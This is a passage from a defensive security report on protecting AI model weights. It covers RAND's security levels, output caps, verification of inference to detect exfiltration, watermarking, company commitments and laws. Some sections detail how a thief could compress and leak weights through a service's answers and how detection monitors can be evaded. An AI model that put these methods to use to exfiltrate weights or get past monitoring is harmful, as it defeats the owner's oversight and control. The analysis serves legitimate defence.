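The person who might copy a model from a phone or tablet often owns the device. The note-taking company's offline tablets each store the 4 GB compressed version. The company can encrypt that file, but the app has to open it without an internet connection, so the key must be on the tablet too.

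An attacker can search the app for the key, or let the app decrypt the model and then copy the weights from memory. Storing the key in the tablet's security chip prevents the first attack, because the key never leaves the chip. But the chip will still unlock the model for the app, and someone with full control of the tablet can read the weights from memory while the app uses them. Many devices have a protected area for fingerprints and payments, but an ordinary app generally can't run a 4 GB model there.

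Giving each tablet its own key provides limited protection because every tablet decrypts its file into the same weights, but it does let the company cut off a single tablet. The app could require a new key every 30 days, so that a lost tablet would stop working within a month. This would also disable the software on a ward that had no connection for six weeks, and it would not affect anyone who had already copied the weights.

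Encryption is still worth the small effort because it stops casual copying and helps against a thief who finds a locked tablet. But the company should assume that the tablet version will leak, and decide what goes into it accordingly. It could train that version without patients' records, accept that its notes will be somewhat worse, and keep the model trained on real consultations on its own servers.

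On a customer's device, such as a hospital's tablet, tampering is easier to prevent than theft because the hospital also wants the tablet to run the approved model. The hospital has no reason to disable the app's signature check, although malware with full control of the tablet could.

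## Letting people use a model without letting them copy it

Most people who work with a model need its results but don't need a copy of its file. The payments company's data scientists do nearly all their work in a shared workspace that runs candidate models and doesn't let anyone download them. Such a workspace is much harder to build at a laboratory where hundreds of researchers work on one model and many need to examine its internals.

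Direct read access is the hardest permission to make safe because nobody can undo its misuse. Administrators can reverse a harmful change to a model by restoring a backup, but they can't take back a copy, and the log may show only an ordinary read by an authorised account.

For its third security level (SL3), RAND advises that nobody should have direct read access to any copy of the weights. Even people authorised to work on the model should reach them only through software that makes copying difficult. RAND admits that many existing workflows break this rule. Popular tools for debugging and for interpretability research, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, need the full weights.

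### Working without the file

RAND suggests three replacements for direct access. The most restrictive lets people call only functions that the security team has reviewed. Through these, customers can send text and get text back. For researchers who train models, RAND proposes two functions. One takes the numbers representing an input and returns the final layer's output. The other takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the input. RAND expects these two functions to support reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning.

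The reviewers have to consider what someone could do by calling a function millions of times. For example, a short program could copy the whole model using a function that returns only one chosen weight per call. RAND also warns against letting researchers run the model with any loss function they like, because an engineer could easily choose one that reveals the weights.

Reviewed functions work well for customers, testers and routine training, but they hinder exploratory work. A researcher who wants to measure something new in the model's fortieth layer has to wait for someone to write and review a function for it.

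A more flexible arrangement lets researchers upload any data and code they like and run the code in the secure environment that holds the weights, but caps the total amount of data that can come out. This permits most interpretability research, provided the researchers do their analysis inside that environment. Suppose a model has 80 layers and produces 8,192 two-byte activations per layer for each token. A researcher allowed 1 GB of output a month could export about 10,000 graphs of 100 KB each, or the full activations for only about 760 tokens (a page and a half of text).

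For work that fits neither arrangement, RAND suggests an isolated network. Researchers can run any code and see unlimited output, but the computers have no outside connections and nobody may carry electronic devices in or out. This protection assumes that people cannot take much away in their heads or on paper. Researchers cannot work remotely or get new software quickly, and RAND expects the approach to be costly and hard to scale.

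### Making a full copy on purpose

Sometimes an organisation needs another copy, for instance to open a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each request, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies, all of which stay under the same access controls, and the organisation monitors and records the copying.

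If a cap makes it impractical to move a model over the network, this approval process for legitimate copies becomes the obvious target for a thief. RAND would let no more than 20 people make copies, compared with 50 who may use the isolated network and 100 who may run their own code under a cap.

### The arithmetic of a cap

RAND's goal is to cap total output across all users at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. Not all of its sample figures meet that goal, but a limit of 400 KB an hour does. It allows 3.5 GB a year, or 0.35% of a 1 TB model. RAND equates this limit to about 100 bits a second, but it is actually about 890 bits, or 111 bytes, so RAND may have meant bytes.

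The other sample figure is a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. Together, the researchers could take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of the same model. To keep the yearly total within 1%, the quota would have to be about 17 MB a month for each account.

A thief may not need the whole file, either. RAND points out that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight, a quarter of the usual 16. It also says that many large models consist of separate experts, so even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities. Someone who took a quarter of the weights at 4 bits each would need only a sixteenth of the file. The table shows how long it would take to copy out a 1 TB model under the 50 quotas, under RAND's 1% goal, and under the 5% a year that RAND gives as an example for SL4, the next level up.

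| What the thief needs | 50 accounts at 1 GB a month | 5% of the file a year | 1% of the file a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file, 1 TB | 20 months | 20 years | 100 years |
| A quarter, 250 GB | 5 months | 5 years | 25 years |
| A sixteenth, 62.5 GB | About 5 weeks | 15 months | 6 years 3 months |

A model can lose most of its commercial lead in twenty months, but not in five weeks. RAND therefore advises owners to set their caps as if the weights were no more than a tenth of the file's size.

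The first column assumes that the thief controls all 50 accounts. A dishonest researcher with one account would need 83 years to copy the whole file and about five years to copy a sixteenth of it. However, a monthly quota, unlike an hourly limit, can be used up in one day and renewed the next. Fifty accounts could take 50 GB of that sixteenth on the last day of one month and the remaining 12.5 GB the next morning.

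The SL3 cap applies only to the interface for running one's own code, and an intruder who controls the server might be able to turn off a limit set in software. For SL4, RAND wants hardware, such as limited-capacity cables, to limit every connection out of the protected area. That area may be one machine or a whole data centre, but during training it has to include the checkpoint storage.

### How small a thief can make a model

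A thief can compress a model much further than an owner who wants it to run well straight away, because the thief can repair some of the damage with extra training after copying it out. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this on two small open-weight models in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026). They replaced groups of weights with entries from a short list of typical patterns, rebuilt each model from those entries and trained it again. The scores below are for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%.

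| Model | Original score | Score after compression and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5% | 55.5% at 2.03 bits per weight |
| | | 54.9% at 1.15 bits |
| | | 48.4% at 0.58 bits |
| Qwen2-7B | 70.5% | 65.5% at 3.01 bits |
| | | 61.2% at 2.26 bits |
| | | 48.5% at 1.5 bits |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model took up about a fourteenth of its original space and lost only 1.6 points on the exam. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, rose by about half, so the damage was greater than the exam score shows. The repair took a billion tokens of training, about 0.01% of what the developer had used. A model with random weights scored no better than guessing after the same training, so the compressed weights had kept most of the original model's knowledge.

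The larger model did much worse, losing 22 points at 1.5 bits. But it got only 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth as many as the smaller model, so the two results are hard to compare.

Brown and colleagues suggest that very large models may be easier to compress, perhaps to 0.1 bits per weight, or a 160th of their original size. With that much compression, an attacker using 50 researchers' quotas could send out a 1 TB model in four days. They base this suggestion on Llama-3-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals. They did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked, so this is an extrapolation. The tested results suggest that RAND's tenfold allowance is about right or slightly too small, but if the extrapolation holds, the allowance is far too small.

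Some models can't be shrunk as much. Kimi K3's developer already distributes it at 4 bits per weight, so reducing it to 1.15 bits would make it only about three and a half times smaller.

### A formula for theft time

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft would take if the weights left through a public service's answers. They assume that an intruder already controls the server and has the unencrypted weights, but can't carry out a disk. The intruder makes the server conceal pieces of the weights in replies to accounts that the intruder also controls. Their formula is:

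days needed = (M × c) ÷ (E × N × s)

M is the model's size in bits, E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of the output that can carry stolen data. The paper calls c the compression ratio, but the formula works only if c is the fraction of the model's size that remains after compression, such as 1/32.

In the example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters, which take up 3.6 TB at 16 bits each. The thief has 200,000 accounts, each of which receives ten pages of text a day, and a tenth of that text can carry weights. Stealing the full model would take 6,000 days, and stealing a copy compressed to a 32nd of its size would take 188. If each account also received one image a day, the full model would take 118 days and the compressed copy less than four.

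Compression would raise the thief's chance of finishing a text-only theft unnoticed from about 0.2% to 83%, assuming a 0.1% chance of detection each day. These figures favour the thief in some ways. The paper treats 200,000 as the most accounts a thief could use without easily being noticed, and it keeps the daily risk of detection the same however busy those accounts are. Compressing the model to a 32nd of its original size leaves half a bit per weight, which is slightly smaller than the size at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost eight points.

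The formula is still useful for comparing defences. Images, voice and video multiply the amount of data going out, so Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished media to users. The language model's servers would then need to send out little more than text.

They also tried to make a model harder to compress by training its weights to be less alike, but this raised the thief's cost by only 3–10%. In another experiment, they kept changing the weights without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. They found that a thief could undo the changes to a single layer fairly easily, but recovering the whole model this way seemed much harder.

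### Checking the answers that leave

A public service has to send out answers, so its owner can't cut outgoing data to almost nothing, but the owner can check whether the model produced those answers. A language model picks each token partly at random, but the random choices come from a starting number called a seed. Given the same model, question and seed, a second server should produce nearly the same answer. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose logging all the answers and regenerating a random sample of them on a separate, trusted server.

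Checking an answer takes less computation than producing it, because the trusted server can process the finished answer in one pass instead of token by token. But even servers that haven't been tampered with sometimes produce different answers to the same prompt. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group their calculations, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one is chosen. An intruder can try to disguise tampering as one of these differences.

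Rinberg and colleagues calculated how much information could pass without triggering the check, whatever method the intruder used. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the limit was less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. They estimate that stealing 1 TB would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They tested four models, with 3 to 30 billion parameters, so these figures may be different for the largest models.

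The estimate also holds only if the trusted server and the logs are free of tampering, the intruder cannot predict which answers the owner will check, and no data leaves by another route. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another, a hundredfold difference in the number of false alarms staff would have to investigate.

The 2025 paper left open how to combine many weak signs into a decision. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, do this with a running score that rises when answers contain more suspicious differences than honest traffic normally does and falls when they contain fewer. They set the alarm so that the chance of it ever going off falsely is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. That guarantee holds only while the questions, the model and the servers stay like those used to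 measure honest traffic, so the owner may have to measure again after an update.

They tested the score on four models with simulated streams of 250 answers. When the intruder did not know the seed, the score caught every theft, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. Intruders who knew the seed were harder to catch. On one model the score caught all but the slowest leaks, and on another it caught none. The older check, set to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, went off in nearly every honest stream and missed the intruders who did not know the seed. This shows that flagging individual tokens is not enough for an alarm system, though it does not refute the 200-fold slowdown.

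Both papers have a co-author at Anthropic, which has an obvious use for the method. Neither paper reports that any company uses it on live traffic.

### Marking copies

If a copy gets out anyway, a watermark in the weights can help trace it. Brown and colleagues spread a 128-bit message across many weights in one layer. The message is meant to record the time and place a copy came from, and adding it took a tenth of a second. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, they could still read the whole message, because an error-correcting code repaired the few damaged bits. They consider this the most promising of the defences they tried.

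The paper does not test the watermark against someone trying to remove it. The fine-tuning was also mild compared with the theft the paper describes, in which the thief compresses the model heavily and then trains it on at least 50 million tokens. A watermark would have to survive both steps to be much use against such a thief.

An owner who gave each data centre's copy a different mark could find out which copy had leaked, but each copy would then have its own hash and need its own signature. The owner would also need the stolen file to read the mark. The file is easy to get if someone posts it online, as happened with Mistral's model, but not if a thief keeps it private and sells only the model's answers. In that case, Warden's method of training a model to give a telltale answer works better, because the owner can test for it with a query.

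### The dispute over caps and headcounts

RAND describes a "heated debate" over capping output among the experts it interviewed. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm that work.

Much of the disagreement over output caps may come from people having different uses in mind. For a 1 TB model, a cap of 5% of the model's size per year allows 137 MB a day, or about 68,000 answers of 2 KB each. That is plenty for a research group that needs results and graphs, but a popular chatbot sends far more. Rinberg and colleagues write that providers often move hundreds of gigabytes a day in and out of their data centres. A strict cap is therefore realistic for research systems, while a public service needs a looser cap and checks on its answers.

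*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the "preliminary" limits Anthropic had set on data leaving the systems that hold its model weights, but doesn't say how tight they were. The company hoped eventually to make them low enough that it would probably detect a theft before it was complete. It reported that setting the limits had already been useful because it forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic thought it might one day have to move the weights to isolated networks.

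*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", where hardware limits how much data can leave over the network. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability work happen inside, and larger transfers travel on encrypted disks. To stay under the limit, a laboratory could summarise results before sending them out, or remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. The draft is mainly for laboratories whose best models do research internally, so it avoids the problem of limiting output from a public chatbot. According to the draft, the limit might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

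RAND's experts also disagreed about whether to limit access to the low tens of people, which opponents considered infeasible and unnecessary. RAND argues that restricted interfaces reduce this conflict because access is no longer all or nothing. Its limits partly satisfy both sides by allowing only 20 people to make copies but 100 to run their own code.

Time limits on access also help. At Anthropic in 2025, an employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expired. If 100 people each needed eight hours of access a month, on average only about one would have it at any moment, so an outsider who stole a random employee's login would probably not get access to the weights. But a dishonest employee could still request access, and Anthropic's standard at the time did not claim to stop insiders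 who could do so. The number of people allowed to request access therefore still matters.

### Why caps do not protect small models

A cap works only if the model is much larger than the results people need from it. Thiergart and colleagues make this a condition of their standard and require other controls when it isn't met. RAND warns that caps may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

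The payments company's fraud model is only 4 MB, so someone could copy it out in ten hours at 400 KB an hour. Limiting the model's yearly output to 1% of its size would allow about 110 bytes a day, enough to check 27 payments at four bytes per score. Under the same rule, the note-taking company's 16 GB model could produce about 220 notes a day, which might be enough for one hospital but not for all the company's customers.

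Encryption keys are a more serious gap because they can unlock large models. A thief who has already copied an encrypted model from a storage bucket needs only a 32-byte key, which could be sent out in less than a second under RAND's hourly limit. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues make the same point about their monitor, which missed leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a sixteenth of a 1 TB model would take about 17 trillion tokens, while leaking a key would take about 8,500, or 17 answers of 500 tokens.

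For a small model, an interface that returns only results is the better choice because its protection does not depend on file size. The payments company already has such an interface in its workspace. The interface can still reveal the weights of a very simple model. Brown and colleagues cite 2016 research that recovered the exact weights of a basic classifier from its answers alone. Limiting queries and hiding exact scores make this harder.

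## How much protection a model needs and what the law requires

Protections range from a list of permissions, which takes a few hours to draw up, to an isolated network, which changes how a whole laboratory works. The protection a model needs depends mainly on who might attack it and how hard they would try. RAND based its five security levels on these two factors in 2024, and company policies and draft standards now use those levels.

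### The five levels and how RAND made them

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Typical additions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Standard security products, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Good practice everywhere, weights only on servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and dishonest employees | Restricted interfaces, two independent layers of security |
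| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations | Limits built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The security levels depend as much on the attacker's effort as on who the attacker is. A skilled gang that sends the same phishing email to ten thousand companies falls under SL2, but if it spends months on one company, it falls under SL3.

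To set the levels, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts (31, according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, twelve came from national security agencies and the security industry, four were independent AI experts and two specialised in insider threats. The researchers also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. They found real cases of most of these, and included a few others because experts thought them likely or said that states already used them in secret.

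The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming the victim was an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. RAND placed each defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the method it blocks. For example, if bribing an engineer scored 1 for amateurs and lone professionals but 3 for crime syndicates, defences against bribery would start at SL3. Eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for states, so a company that planned only for criminals might overlook them.

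The scores are rough because most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND describes the results as a centre of opinion, not an average. The scores may also make defences look stronger than they are, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top state operations they knew of had never become public.

The experts agreed strongly on what SL1 and SL2 require and differed only over details of SL3, but they disagreed about almost everything in SL4 and SL5. Some believed the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a determined major power. A company that says it has reached SL4 is therefore saying only that it has the listed measures in place, and nobody can yet say with much confidence how well those measures would work.

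### Work on SL5 since 2024

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that achieving it would probably require help from national security agencies. The main attempt to make it possible is a draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues at the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025. The attacker they describe has the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. They want laboratories to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to implement it within six months of deciding to.

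The first draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange. It bases its building requirements on the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and it requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every link between sites. Some of the hardware it calls for does not exist yet. For instance, the draft calls for accelerators that can protect themselves even if an attacker controls the rest of the machine, but NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators still depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory.

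Staff may be a harder problem than chips. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough without government involvement, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that only governments can provide the counter-intelligence support and physical isolation that SL5 requires, and that market forces will not fund protection at that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

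### Three models and their likely attackers

A garden-furniture wholesaler with 30 staff has trained a small model on its past orders to forecast next month's sales. Few people would target this file specifically. The realistic dangers are malware that hits companies at random, a former employee whose login still works, and someone saving the wrong version by accident. SL1 is enough for the model. The spreadsheet of past orders deserves more care, because a competitor could learn more from it.

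For the wholesaler, a damaged model would cost more than a stolen one. If an altered forecast led it to buy 3,000 parasols at $40 each instead of 300, it would have $108,000 tied up in unwanted stock. Few people should have write access, but the cheapest protection is to require someone to confirm any order more than twice the size of last year's.

The second model belongs to a hospital, which trained it on its own patients' scans. It reads chest X-rays and moves suspected cases of collapsed lung to the front of the queue. Criminals often attack hospitals, but usually for ransom, and few would make a special effort to get this file. That suggests SL2. But SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and a hospital has many, so it should add two measures from SL3: requiring a second person to approve access to the weights, and regularly comparing the running system with an approved baseline. It can skip other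 SL3 measures, such as routine sweeps of the building for hidden devices.

Tampering could do the most harm here too, since an altered model might leave an urgent patient at the back of the queue. The hospital should check the model's signature each time the model loads, and test it every week on a fixed set of X-rays with known diagnoses. If the hospital bought the model from a supplier, it should ask for a signed version.

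A state might try to steal a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. How much protection a model needs depends on what it can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry guard against opportunistic theft once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons. It recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons, or that could automate research.

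Thiergart and colleagues would go further, and name a laboratory close to fully automating AI research as a main reason to build SL5. Their position is easier to defend under RAND's own definitions, because SL4 covers a state's ordinary operations, and a state might make stealing a model that could do the work of a leading research team its highest priority. Nobody can buy SL5 at present, so the developer of such a model has to delay it, limit where it runs, or accept that a determined state could probably steal it.

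RAND designed the scale around theft and deliberately left out the protection of a model's integrity, although some of its measures help with both. This gap matters for all three organisations. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary US standards that would cover theft and integrity together, in three levels modelled on RAND's. They would include records of where training data came from, fingerprints for each model version, and checks that the weights in use are the approved ones. The paper focuses particularly on "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies in a model to serve some person or group.

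### When the weights are already public

RAND excludes open-weight models from its scale because securing one copy achieves nothing when anyone can download another. A hospital that runs an unmodified copy of Kimi K3, for example, has no reason to encrypt it or limit who can read it.

A hospital that runs a freely downloadable model still needs its own copy to be the right one, because someone who changed the weights on its server would affect its patients. Anyone can be allowed to read the files, but write access needs to be strictly limited, and the hospital needs to check the files against the hashes or signature that the developer published. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on its own records, the resulting weights or adapter are private, so read access to them needs to be restricted too.

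A developer cannot take back published weights, so RAND advises deciding beforehand whether the model's risks justify controlling access to it.

### What the leading companies commit to

By November 2025 at least twelve companies had published or announced safety frameworks for their most capable models, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). These frameworks rely largely on what *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", under which a company applies certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability.

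Anthropic has published the most detail. Its current standard for weights, ASL-3, aims to stop most criminals, activist hackers and corporate spies. Its February 2026 Risk Report lists the attackers it does not aim to stop: state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 therefore aims for less protection than RAND's SL3, which covers insiders.

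The company widened the exclusion of insiders in May 2025, when it first activated ASL-3. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from prompts that bypass the model's safeguards. This argument is reasonable for amateurs seeking weapons but weaker for a foreign state, which needs only one employee to steal a copy.

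In 2026 Anthropic also changed what it promises for future models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earlier policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protection in place before reaching the next capability level. Anthropic now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because a careful developer that stopped alone would let less careful ones take the lead. It therefore recommends SL4 for the industry but says it cannot promise to follow that recommendation by itself. It promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to fund ambitious security research. It would also delay its work if it had a clear lead over every competitor and could not yet make a strong case that the risk was contained.

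That recommendation is now a near-term concern. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. Three months earlier, its protections still did not cover attacks by the most capable states. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report, notes the company's view that no leading developer could stop such attackers.

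Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels (SLs) directly. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends that the whole field apply SL2 to models that pass its thresholds for help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 to those that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 to those that could fully automate it. Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind links the value of these measures to adoption by others. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires stronger security for models the company rates "High" or "Critical" and lists practices such as access management and layered defences, but does not tie them to RAND's levels.

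No outside evaluator appears to have published a finding that any of the three companies meets a particular RAND level. A leader of the SL5 Task Force said in *Security*, a May 2025 talk, that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which SL2 forbids. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticised Anthropic for setting no measurable security target. The International AI Safety Report's 2025 update cites a study of earlier voluntary promises, in which companies did worst on securing weights.

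Anthropic lets outsiders test some of its defences. Someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The test was serious, but it did not cover weight security. The August report lists ten weight-security controls and omits caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. Withholding the caveats is understandable because they could help a thief, but readers cannot judge the list without them. Anthropic's policy also requires a yearly outside review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether they worked. A Risk Report that covers models past the research threshold and leaves out important information must go to an outside reviewer, who sees the full text.

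### Laws and codes

| Law or code | Whom it binds | Stealing weights | Changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Covered, if the weights are unreleased | Covered, if the weights are unreleased |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from 1 January 2027 | Covered, in similar terms | Covered, in similar terms |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that sign it | Covered, unless a more capable model is free to download | Partly, through measures against sabotage |
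| UK AI cyber security code | Nobody | Covered | Covered |

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must follow its framework or risk a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by publishing modest plans and keeping to them.

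California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft or alteration of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and no one was hurt, this rule would not require the developer to report the theft.

New York's act closely follows California's wording on weights. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports the same revenue threshold as California's, a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

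In the EU, the AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's figure, poses such a risk. Companies must show compliance either through the voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, or by other means. Those that sign the code state which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and non-state outside groups. They must report a serious breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning about it, even if no one has been hurt.

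The EU code is also the only one of the four that exempts a model from its security commitment if anybody can download a more capable one. This makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but it makes less sense for tampering, because customers rely on the weaker model's answers just as much.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary but has the widest reach of the four. It applies to developers and operators of AI systems, whatever their size, and is the only one that covers the wholesaler and the hospital. Under the code, both developers and operators should track and protect their models, and developers should publish hashes so that recipients can verify what they receive. The code became the basis for ETSI's standard.

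The hospital also has older duties under EU and British data protection law, which requires any organisation that handles personal data to keep it secure in proportion to the risk. This explicitly includes protecting the data's integrity and availability as well as its confidentiality. If the X-ray model retains patients' data, these duties extend to the model file. The wholesaler has no comparable duty for a model that contains no personal data, although it must take reasonable steps to keep the file secret if it wants to claim the file as a trade secret.

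### The argument over cost

Strict controls slow research down, and RAND's experts expected some of the controls for SL4 and SL5 to harm collaboration and company culture as well. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that security reduces innovation, and a laboratory that falls behind may lose the income that pays for its security.

Critics also fear that strict security concentrates power. Only a few companies could afford special buildings, vetted staff and eight layers of defence, and they would need close ties to a government. Outside researchers would find it harder to examine the models. Within a company, a rule that only twenty people may handle the weights gives them a good deal of control that their colleagues cannot easily check.

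Supporters reply that a theft, unlike a delay, is permanent. RAND cites the Meta and Mistral leaks, which nobody could reverse. The August report argues that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close other routes to a model's abilities by checking customers and making distillation harder.

The supporters have the better case when a model is well ahead of anything free to download, because the possible loss is large and permanent. Their case weakens as free models catch up, and they have almost no case for the wholesaler. The worry about power is a good reason to limit secrecy, but it is also a reason to control changes strictly, since a few people who could secretly alter a widely used model would have more power than people who could only copy it. Anthropic accepts this point in its recommendations, which call for controls that bind even the chief executive for models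 that automate research.

If only one company pays for SL4, it is also the only one delayed. If every developer waits for the others, none will reach SL4. A law could solve this by setting the same minimum for everyone, but California and New York let each developer write its own framework, and the EU code lets each signatory choose most of the attackers it plans for.
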